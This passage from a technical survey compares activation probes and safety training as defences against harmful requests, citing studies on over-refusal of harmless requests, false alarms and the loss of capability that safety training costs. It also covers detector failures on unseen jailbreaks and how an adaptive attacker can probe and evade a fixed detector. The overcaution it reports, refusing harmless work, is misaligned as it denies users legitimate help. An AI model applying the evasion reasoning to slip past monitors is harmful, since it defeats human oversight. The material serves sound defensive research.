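Xie and colleagues measured an unusually large drop in performance in the experiment described above. They tested s1.1-7B on mathematics, graduate-level science and a broad set of academic subjects, before and after fine-tuning on each full collection. They suspected that much of the damage came from the style of the examples, whose reasoning and answers other models had written, so they had s1.1-7B restate each example in its own words before training on it. If a restatement ran too long or turned into commentary on the task, they used the original text.

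| Training data | Reasoning score, original examples | Reasoning score, restated examples | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Without this training, the model's reasoning score was 57.8%. Training on about 1,000 examples lowered it by 17 to 39 percentage points, and restating the examples recovered 3 to 30 points. The larger s1.1-32B lost 21 points with the original DirectRefusal examples and 8 with the restated ones, though one of the four reasoning tests was different.

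A model with high safety scores could still be unsafe. On BeaverTails, a separate collection of harmful requests, the model trained on R1-ACT still gave harmful answers 40% of the time, down from 55%.

Xie and colleagues also tried QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With restated examples, 98.7% of responses were safe and the reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's. This shows that a model can learn to refuse without becoming worse at reasoning, so the tax may be avoidable. With the original examples, QLoRA left the scores on three of the four safety tests unchanged and slightly worsened the fourth. That training may have had little effect, so comparing the two sets of examples is not very informative.

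Sun and colleagues trained two general chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. The models kept most of their knowledge but became worse at following precise instructions, such as a required format or length.

| Model and training | Knowledge (MMLU) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| after fine-tuning | 70.0% | 57.1% |
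| after DPO | 66.2% | 41.2% |
| after fine-tuning, then DPO | 69.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 73.5% | 64.3% |
| after fine-tuning | 72.0% | 57.3% |
| after DPO | 73.4% | 63.2% |
| after fine-tuning, then DPO | 72.1% | 51.9% |

A developer who checked only a knowledge test would miss most of this damage.

To reduce it, Sun and colleagues removed the part of each training step that would affect the model's general abilities. A training program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to change the weights. The researchers computed the gradient g for the safety examples, and separate gradients for a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. From the latter they derived perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … of length 1, and then subtracted the overlap:

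g′ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂ − …

In a model with only two weights, the safety gradient might be (3, 4) and the direction that affects helpfulness (1, 0). The overlap is 3, and subtracting it along that direction leaves an adjusted gradient of (0, 4). Training then changes only the second weight, which does not affect helpfulness. This protection is approximate, because the directions shift as the weights change and the program recomputes them only every few steps.

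For Llama trained in both stages, the method raised the instruction-following score from 43.3% to 57.7%, still about 10 points below the original. It also lowered the safety score from 99.9% to 94.5% on one collection of harmful requests and from 59.4% to 45.8% on another. For plain fine-tuning, it increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

Other methods described earlier reduce ability much less. Circuit breakers, for example, barely changed Llama-3-8B's chat quality score. The size of the loss evidently depends on the training method, the examples and the test, so a 39-point loss reflects one training recipe more than safety training in general.

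### Harmless requests that a trained model refuses

Over-refusal often comes from the harmless parts of harmful training examples. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "can you help me" and the harmless idea of making a video. A model that learns to refuse the request may also learn to associate these harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers, with refusal.

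GPT-4o extracted the triggers by rewriting each harmful training request to remove the harmful intent. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without refusals was then fine-tuned on the harmful requests, mixed with ordinary harmless ones. The model refused 71% of the rewritten requests, up from 4% before training. When GPT-4o rewrote them again with some of the original details left out, the model refused 45%. The more a harmless request resembled the training data, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

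As a remedy, Xue and colleagues replaced the roughly 22,000 general harmless examples in the training mix with 248 examples built from the triggers.

| Llama 3 without refusals | Before training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refused: database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refused: everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
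| Refused: harmless requests that sound harmful | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success: SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success: HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

With the matched examples, the model answered far more harmless requests, though attacks succeeded slightly more often. It still refused a fifth of everyday requests.

No company would release a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics questions, so the result for the general examples shows how badly a simple training recipe can fail, not how commercial models behave. The results also depend on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the same 22,000 examples, the model refused no mathematics questions and only 2.1% of database queries, but still refused 98.5% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot",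 which can misclassify a partial answer.

### Differences between languages

Safety training can also reduce the quality of answers without causing a refusal, and the loss may depend on the user's language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compares four safety-trained models with versions whose refusals other developers had removed. The comparison uses 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding English requests and their translations into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. A language model judged which version's answer was more helpful. The researchers define the safety cost in a language as the share of comparisons that the version without refusals won, with ties counting as half.

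The table gives the average safety cost in the other five languages minus the cost in English, in percentage points. The last column includes only pairs of answers with similar lengths, since a judge may favour longer answers.

| Model | Extra cost outside English | Similar lengths only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

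Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently interferes more with harmless answers in other languages than in English, but their results clearly show this for only two of the four models. In Qwen3, the training interfered less outside English. This seems to reflect weaker protection, since the training also left the model less safe in those languages than in English.

On two of the three sets of requests, refusals explained little of the difference. When both versions answered, the judge usually preferred one because it gave more usable detail or covered more of the question, so a count of refusals would not measure this loss.

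The measure shows how the cost varies between languages, but a positive cost is not necessarily a net loss. In a check on part of the data from Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, the judge found the safety-trained version's answers more helpful overall than the other version's in both English and Korean. The safety-trained version scored 0.68 in English and 0.56 in Korean (0.5 would be a tie).

Detectors could have similar gaps. A probe fitted mostly on English examples might flag harmless requests in Thai more often, or miss more of the harmful ones, and an operator would have to test each language to find out.

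### False alarms

A detector's equivalent of over-refusal is the false alarm. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its detector catches 90% of harmful requests with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 90 harmful requests and flags 0.001 × 999,900, or about 1,000, harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

so eleven out of twelve flags are mistakes, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of harmless requests. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

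A second check is usually a more realistic way to reduce false alarms. If a guard model confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, 81 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones remain flagged, so the service misses nine more harmful requests but avoids about 950 false alarms.

The complete system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. If 100 in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, the other 400 flagged requests would be harmless. Safety training can cause many more refusals. In the experiment with circuit breakers, it raised the share of WildChat conversations that Llama-3-8B refused from 2.2% to 6.2%, or by 40,000 per million.

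These two figures don't show that detectors are a hundred times more precise. WildChat contains some harmful requests, which a model ought to refuse. Circuit breakers cover many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's system covers only help with weapons of mass destruction. Detectors covering as many kinds of harm would produce more false alarms. The model behind Anthropic's system also refuses some requests itself.

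False alarms also affect some users more than others, so a low average rate across ordinary conversations can hide a serious problem for one profession. With a rate of 0.05% across all traffic, most people may never see a false alarm, while a biologist sees them every week.

### The hard case of cybersecurity

Security professionals and attackers ask many of the same questions. To measure how this affects a detector, Kramár and colleagues used harmless security requests, such as explaining how a well-known past breach worked or checking code for vulnerabilities. They also used longer harmless conversations about security, which resembled ones that gradually turn into attacks.

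The first column below gives the results for the probe they selected. For the second, they chose the threshold with missed attacks weighted one fifth as much, so that the probe would flag fewer requests. The third is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model in their cascade.

| | Probe | Probe, more lenient | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
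| Flagged: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Flagged: harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |

The selected probe was about ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as an ordinary coding prompt. A security professional who asked 50 harmless security questions a day would trigger three or four false alarms on average. The more lenient setting would reduce this to one but miss twice as many short attacks. Kramár and colleagues accepted this burden deliberately when they chose the threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question.

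Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks but flagged twice as many harmless security questions, so a larger and more expensive classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If an attacker and a defender send exactly the same question, no probe, guard model or trained refusal can tell them apart from the text alone.

Anthropic tries to reduce the harm from mistakes, rather than eliminate them, by passing blocked requests to an older model and relaxing some safeguards for vetted customers. A user with a routine question may lose little by getting the older model's answer, but for difficult work the weaker answer may be nearly as bad as a refusal. Vetting gives the company information about users that it can't get from the text of their requests, but the company has to check applicants, and independent researchers may struggle to qualify.

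Even with these arrangements, stopping a new attack can make the service worse for other users. Anthropic's fix for the technique that Amazon's researchers reported, for example, made it worse for routine coding.

A model with safety training can instead give a partial answer, explaining a vulnerability in general terms but leaving out the working attack. Everyone then gets the same reduced answer, including professionals who need the details, unless the developers also train the model to recognise who is entitled to more.

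### Updating a defence

Developers have to revise either defence when someone finds a new attack. To update a probe, they add examples of the attack, collect the model's activations on them, refit the weights and choose a new threshold. This doesn't change the model's answers to requests the probe doesn't flag, so the developers mainly need to check what the probe now flags and misses.

Changing the model itself can affect any of its answers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues favour keeping the defence separate because training it into the model risks side effects on performance, makes the model harder to patch, and complicates an already complex training process. They do not measure these effects, but Sun and colleagues' results support the first concern. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score fell from 64.3% to 57.3% after one stage of safety training and to 51.9% after a second. Similar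 losses might accumulate if a developer responded to every new attack with another round of training. Llama's results were less regular, since DPO alone did slightly more damage than both stages together.

Fine-tuning a small model takes only hours, so most of the work in an update is probably testing. Developers have to check the retrained model's general abilities, how often it refuses harmless requests, and its resistance to both old attacks and the new one. They also have to recheck any probe that reads its activations.

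Developers who switch to a new base model have to redo work for both defences. A probe's weights are tied to one model's activations, so developers have to run the new model over all the training examples and fit the probe again. They can keep the examples and labels, and a guard model that reads only text can often be reused unchanged. Developers also have to repeat safety training on the new model. They can reuse most of their examples, but Xie and colleagues' restated examples are in one particular model's words, so developers who used that method would need to produce them again.

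Both defences need further work after training. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software can work as jailbreaks, even when the classifier itself is sound. They recommend testing the whole system and regularly paying people to attack it, because automated tests can lead developers to prepare for a narrow set of attacks. Their programme offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak.

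## How each defence handles attacks it has not seen

Developers train both defences on examples, but users will also send harmful requests that differ from those examples. A request with a new subject, jailbreak style or phrasing can get past a defence, even if the user knows nothing about the defence.

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn the vocabulary and sentence patterns of their training examples, not whether a request is harmful.

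### Probes that worked only on familiar data

The researchers trained each probe on at most 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and at most 500 harmful requests from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each probe's input was the activation at the last token in the model's last layer. Every probe was more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the two collections it was trained on.

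They then tested the probes on three new collections, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). The table gives the range of results across seven models with 4 to 72 billion weights.

| Harmful training data | Correct on familiar data | Dolly: correctly passed | HarmBench: caught | AdvBench: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
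| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes' accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the harmful collections but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly. They therefore failed mainly by classifying unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless. Larger models gave no clear advantage.

Some of the probes had learned almost nothing about harm. For four of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless requests in Dolly than of either harmful collection. On Llama-3.1-70B, it flagged 5.4% of Dolly but only 0.5% of HarmBench. Lowering the threshold is unlikely to fix such a probe. The probe may have learned to tell questions from commands, because ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca contains mostly commands. If so, it would treat the requests in AdvBench as harmless, since they are also commands.

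The researchers trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, to see how well a detector could do from wording alone. Its accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%, nearly as good as the probes'. They did not run this comparison on new collections. The classifier's high accuracy shows that the usual test is too easy, but not that probes rely only on wording.

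### Harmless sentences built like harmful ones

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones but kept the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had flagged at least 98% of the original requests also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions.

GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to break the original sentence pattern, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Some of the sentences had been unnatural before, and rephrasing probably fixed that too, so sentence structure may not explain the whole difference. The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which includes questions like how to kill a Python process.

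When Wang, Wei and colleagues prompted three of the models directly to say whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had not learned to read that distinction from the activations.

### How far the criticism reaches

Wang, Wei and colleagues checked several simple explanations for the probes' failures. Probes that read the first or middle layer also failed on AdvBench, as did probes on models without chat or safety training. Two other types of classifier, including a small neural network, made the same mistakes on the altered sentences.

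However, every probe in these experiments was trained on one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, so it could use any difference between them, including length, tone or punctuation, to predict the labels. Training did not penalise this, because the data included no harmless requests written in the style of the harmful collection.

Developers can add such examples, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) did for prompt injection in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page. They first showed that the standard test is easy to pass without activations, since the position of a text in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough for an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

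They then trained probes on pairs that matched each attack with either the same conversation without the injected instructions or harmless text with similar formatting. Across six open models, this cut false alarms on harmless look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. With thresholds set on ordinary traffic, the new probes also caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model, up from 91%. In applications missing from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and the threshold.

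*When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations contain anything beyond wording. It used instructions to household robots that are dangerous only because of physics, such as putting a metal fork in a microwave. The researchers built 10,000 instructions by combining objects with places, and balanced them so that neither the object nor the place alone revealed whether an instruction was dangerous. A classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing. A probe on a middle-to-late layer of a small model reached 0.718 on combinations that were not in its training data.

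The probe therefore detected something about how the object and place interact, although 0.718 is far too low for a dependable detector. Detectors for ordinary harmful text also worked poorly on physical danger. One method, which compares activations with stored examples, caught fewer than a fifth of the physically dangerous instructions when trained only on harmful text. A probe can detect more than wording and still cover only the kind of harm in its training data.

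For ordinary harmful requests, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes have a smaller advantage over word-based classifiers. The probes clearly beat these classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of that lead disappeared on an independent set of prompts. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

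### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers often combine several datasets and reserve a random part for testing. The test requests are new, but the probe has seen others from the same sources. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this inflates the results. He assembled about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, treating two similar ones as one. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. For each dataset, he trained a probe on all the others and tested it on that dataset.

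| Model | AUROC, familiar sources | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin's probe also does worse on new data, but the drop is much smaller than the one Wang, Wei and colleagues found. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, read its last layer, and used AdvBench and HarmBench as new data. Probes trained on a single harmful collection caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the collection, while Fomin's, trained on more varied data, caught 91%. On HarmBench, the single-collection probes caught 8% and 29%, and Fomin's caught 43%, which is still less than half. The studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that varied training data prevents much of the drop.

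An average also doesn't show how much the results vary. The probe caught 99% of one unfamiliar set of prompt injections on Llama but none of the same set on the smallest Qwen model. On Llama, it wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the Dolly dataset but 17% of a set of ordinary business emails. A developer could not have predicted these differences from the probe's near-perfect scores on familiar sources.

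Fomin found that a simple classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. Some datasets contain only harmful prompts and others only harmless ones, so a probe can score well by recognising the source. But this can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell substantially on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin tried to remove the information about the source by deleting the 16 directions that best distinguished the datasets, but average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Detection improved by 21 points on one set of prompt injections and worsened by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that help identify harm. None of the seven fixes he tried, including giving some examples more weight, gained more than 0.7 points.

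Guard models and probes tend to miss different kinds of requests. Fomin compared his held-out probe with Llama Guard at similar false positive rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard). Llama Guard caught more of the plainly harmful requests (97%, against 65% for the probe) but fewer of the jailbreaks (29%, against 60%). The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Fomin did not choose Llama Guard's training data. It still shows that a probe's failures on unfamiliar data are not enough reason to prefer a guard model.

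### Asking the model to classify the request first

Models can often recognise harm when asked, so a detector might do better if the model has just been asked whether the request is harmful. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested this on 13 datasets, again holding out each one. After the user's request, they added a 29-token instruction telling the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of this instruction. The system then removed the instruction from its stored computation so that the instruction did not affect the answer the user received.

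The table averages results over the nine datasets that contain harmful prompts. The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts the probe catches when it flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Caught, no instruction | Caught, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.897 | 0.936 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.917 | 0.949 | 18% | 42% |
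| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.942 | 0.947 | 30% | 35% |

The gain in AUROC was at most about 0.04, but on Llama and Gemma the probe caught many more attacks at the stricter setting. The best of these probes still missed about half of the unfamiliar attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

David and Fomin also replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels A and B. The AUROC on Llama rose almost as much as with the real labels. They conclude that asking the model to classify prompts makes harmful and harmless ones easier to separate, whatever the labels are. At the 1% false positive rate, however, the meaningless labels reduced the share of harmful prompts caught on Llama from 31% to 22%, so an operator who compared only AUROC could easily choose the wrong instruction.

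The instruction also helped more elaborate probes, including ones that combine scores from every token. In 92% of the combinations of probe design, model and instruction that the researchers tried, the probe did better with the instruction than without it. The best wording depended on the probe, though. The tests used only single requests to chat models, so they do not show whether the gain would hold in long conversations or in material that an agent reads.

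These detection rates also assume the right threshold. David and Fomin calculated the 1% rate from the harmless test prompts, but an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing new traffic. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. They set its threshold in advance to flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless validation prompts, but on one model it flagged 0.5% of the harmless text prompts in the test set, at least five times the target rate.

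Resetting the threshold takes little effort and can help considerably. When Azov and colleagues moved their settings to a new model, recalibrating only the threshold raised the F1 score on text from 0.62 to 0.79. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. Operators need representative examples from the new setting to recalibrate, and examples of rare attacks are the hardest to collect.

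### Which changes cause the most trouble

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes for cyberattack requests on some of these differences separately. The table compares the mean linear probe, the rolling-window probe they selected and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Type of attack | In the probes' training data? | Missed by mean linear probe | Missed by selected probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
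|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short request | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversation over several turns | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Request inside a very long prompt | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Request rewritten as a story | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

For the long prompts, the researchers placed attacks before, after or within large amounts of code. For the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a narrative around each attack, and an automated check confirmed that the attack still led to a harmful answer.

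Training on a type of attack did not reliably predict how well the probe would detect it. The selected probe missed only 2.4% of the jailbreaks, which it was not trained on, but a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included similar conversations. This is probably because many ready-made jailbreaks add text around a request but leave the request itself intact, so a probe that detects a short run of high scores can still find it. Rewriting a request as a story hides the original wording, and a multi-turn attack spreads the harmful intent over the whole conversation.

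Results on familiar attacks did not predict results on new ones. AlphaEvolve produced two probe designs that missed nearly the same share of short attacks (9.3% and 9.7%), but one missed 42% of the jailbreaks and the other 11%.

A low miss rate can also come from flagging too much. A linear probe that used a moving average missed only 14% of the stories and 5% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security and 14% of the very long harmless prompts.

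The language model did better than the selected probe on stories and multi-turn attacks, probably because both require understanding the whole text. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of the stories, more than the smaller Flash, so a larger model was not always better. Pro also flagged fewer harmless security questions, so part of the difference may be that it was less likely to flag any text. The selected probe had the lowest miss rate of the three detectors on long prompts and jailbreaks.

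### Trained models on unfamiliar requests

Safety training also transfers imperfectly. One of Xie and colleagues' models responded safely to nearly all the harmful requests in one set but gave many harmful answers to those in another. Kumar and colleagues more than halved harmful answers to unfamiliar requests by changing the order of the training data. How well a trained model handles new requests therefore depends heavily on the training method, as a probe's results depend on its design.

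These results can't be compared directly with a probe's miss rates, because they measure different things on different attacks. Few studies test trained models and detectors on the same attacks. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested both in *SafeDream* on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker moves in small steps from innocent questions towards harmful ones.

Their detector reads a middle-to-late layer of Qwen2.5-7B at every turn and produces a risk score. It then adds up the evidence over the conversation:

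G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Here Λ is the turn's risk score converted to log-odds, and κ is the average Λ for harmless conversations. Log-odds are 0 at a risk of 50% and negative below that. The total G stays near 0 while the conversation looks ordinary, and the detector raises an alarm when G passes a threshold.

Suppose κ is −2, the threshold is 4, and four turns have log-odds of −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. The running total is 0.5 after the first turn, then 1.5, 3 and 5, so the fourth turn triggers the alarm, although no turn has a risk score above 50%. The running total can catch a gradual attack that a detector judging each turn separately would miss.

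If the total is high but still below the threshold, a small model predicts the activations over the next three turns. It simulates eight continuations with attack messages and eight with harmless ones. The detector raises an early alarm if the attack continuations lead to a much higher total. Without this step, the detector caught 75% of attacks on the main benchmark instead of 89%.

### How the comparison scores a trained model

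Yan and colleagues compared their detector with three models they had safety-trained from the same Qwen model. The first used circuit breakers, the second (X-Boundary) used both single-turn and multi-turn safety data, and the third (TARS) used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason about safety. These models don't raise alarms, so the researchers treated a refusal as one. At each turn, they gave the trained model the conversation so far and used a guard model to judge whether its response was a refusal. The first refusal counted as the moment of detection, and a refusal in a harmless conversation counted as a false alarm.

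The harmless conversations covered the same topics as the attacks, so a detector could not succeed by recognising the topic.

| Defence | XGuard-Train: caught / false alarms | SafeDialBench: caught / false alarms | SafeMTData: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 84.5% / 9.4% | 80.2% / 7.1% | 79.7% / 8.4% |
| X-Boundary | 87.9% / 7.0% | 83.0% / 9.4% | 81.3% / 9.1% |
| TARS | 85.4% / 5.9% | 81.9% / 5.7% | 81.4% / 4.2% |
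| SafeDream | 88.7% / 7.9% | 91.8% / 6.6% | 89.7% / 8.0% |

On XGuard-Train, the largest benchmark, the detector and X-Boundary performed almost equally well. On the other two, the detector caught about eight or nine points more than the best trained model. TARS had the fewest false alarms on every benchmark.

The scoring does not measure which system would give fewer harmful answers. It counts an attack as caught if a trained model refuses once, even if the model complies on the next turn. It counts the attack as missed if the model replies with safe general information, and it might do the same if a model with circuit breakers produces incoherent text. The method therefore favours models that openly refuse and could undervalue those that learn to give partial answers.

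The detector also had an advantage in training. Yan and colleagues trained it on four fifths of each benchmark and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts, so it had already seen attacks from the same source. The safety-trained models learned from the data supplied with each published method. The researchers acknowledge that their detector may need retraining for entirely new kinds of attack. Their results show that a detector can do very well when trained on examples of a multi-turn attack style, but not that it generalises better than safety training.

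On average, the detector raised an alarm 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the first harmful answer, while the trained models refused 0.23 to 0.55 turns before it. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three classifiers flagged it. When one classifier was enough, the first harmful answer came sooner, and on the main benchmark every defence reacted after it, the detector by 1.5 turns and TARS by 2.3. The detector was still the earliest, but whether it was early enough depends on how much harm an operator is willing to allow.

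### Comparisons that disagree

*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also supports detection. It tested five defences on eleven attacks, including circuit breakers, Llama Guard and a detector called Hidden State Guard that reads activations. The detector did best, reducing attack success to nearly zero for nine of the eleven attacks. It caused little or no loss of accuracy on mathematics and logic problems, but these look nothing like harmful requests, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on sensitive but legitimate questions. The detector also needs an extra pass through a model, so it lacks the main computational saving of an ordinary probe.

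Two tests described earlier favoured training instead. Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers stopped more attacks on average than their probes, and Fang and colleagues' trained model resisted attacks that a classifier on activations often missed. Each of these studies compares particular detectors with particular training methods, and none shows that one approach is generally better on unfamiliar attacks.

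In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) tested four defences that act while the model runs, alongside a model with no added defence. The study can't help settle whether detection or refusal training handles unseen attacks better, because none of the defences involved new safety training. In November 2026, Mitra also added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

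### Learning from a few examples of a new attack

If no defence reliably stops new attacks, developers can try to adapt quickly once they have seen one. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed this as an alternative to building a perfectly robust defence in advance. Developers use a language model to write many variations of the few attacks they have observed, which the paper calls jailbreak proliferation, and then train their defence on these variations.

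The most promising method in the study fine-tuned a guard model. It substantially reduced the success of both the observed type of attack and related attacks outside the training examples, but modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. The proliferation step was important for protecting against new variations when only a few examples were available.

Developers can refit a probe or retrain the model in the same way, but either defence needs new harmless examples as well as new attacks. Without the harmless examples, it may block harmless requests, as did the model that Xie and colleagues trained on ten examples and the probes that Kale and Vishwanath trained without matched pairs.

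*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts how strongly selected attention heads contribute. Its training sets contain only 30 or 120 prompts, half of them harmless, and cover three types of attack. The evaluation uses those three types and six that were not in training, with 235 new harmful prompts for each. It also counts refusals of 500 ordinary requests and 250 harmless requests that contain harmful-sounding content, so a defence can't do well just by blocking more.

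Companies already update their defences after new attacks, as Anthropic did with the technique that Amazon's researchers found. But Anthropic could respond only because the researchers reported it. An attacker who keeps a new jailbreak private can continue using it until the operator's monitoring detects it.

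## How an adaptive attacker can target each defence

An attacker who studies a defence looks for the requests it handles worst, so its average miss rate may be a poor predictor of how often it will fail under attack. The attacker's success depends on their access. Most people can only send prompts to a hosted model. Some also learn when the detector has flagged them, some have a copy of the model's weights, and some find a service that doesn't run the detector.

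### Sending prompts and reading the answers

An attacker who can only send prompts must learn about a defence from the answers, and safety training reveals more than a detector does. A trained model may refuse outright, hedge, or give a general explanation without the details, and these differences show how close an attempt came to succeeding. A detector either blocks a request or lets it pass. If the block message matches the model's own refusals, the attacker can't tell which defence stopped the request.

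Attackers can also practise on open models. Many of these have safety training similar to the hosted model's, so a jailbreak that works on one may also work on the hosted model. A private detector is harder to practise on because nobody outside the company has a copy.

Safety training is therefore more vulnerable at this level of access. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues as evidence that determined attackers still defeat current training methods.

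### Learning when the detector fires

Operators often tell users when a detector has flagged a request, which helps legitimate users understand why they got a poor answer. If the detector cuts an answer off partway, an attacker can also tell roughly which passage raised its score.

This feedback helps an attacker more against the detector than against the trained model, whose refusals were already visible. Each attempt now gives the attacker up to one bit of information about the detector. The attacker needs only one prompt that gets past the detector and produces a useful answer, and doesn't need to know the detector's weights to find it. Learning 4,096 weights to 8-bit precision would take at least 32,768 attempts, and many more in practice, because an attacker chooses words and can't set the activations directly.

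A numerical score from the detector would help an attacker far more than a yes or no, since it would show whether each change made a prompt look more or less harmful. Operators can easily keep scores private. They can also record flags silently and review the conversations later, which gives the attacker no feedback but lets the harmful answer through.

### Why a fixed detector leaves gaps

Trial and error can succeed only if some prompt gets a harmful answer while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. There is good reason to expect such prompts to exist. A simple probe computes w·h + b, and many different activation vectors h give the same result. With w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4), the vectors (2, −1, 0.5) and (0, 1, −1) differ in every position, yet w·h is 0.9 for both. In general,

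w·(h + v) + b = w·h + b whenever w·v = 0

so any change v at right angles to w leaves the score as it was. If h has 4,096 numbers, the probe responds to one direction and ignores the other 4,095.

Many different activations can also lead a model to the same harmful answer, and the probe detects only those that resemble its training examples along w. The model may not depend on w to write the answer, even if w is the direction that best separates harmful examples from harmless ones. If the model couldn't write the answer without strong activity along w, the probe would be very hard to evade. High accuracy on test data doesn't show that the model depends on w, because it measures only how well w separates the examples.

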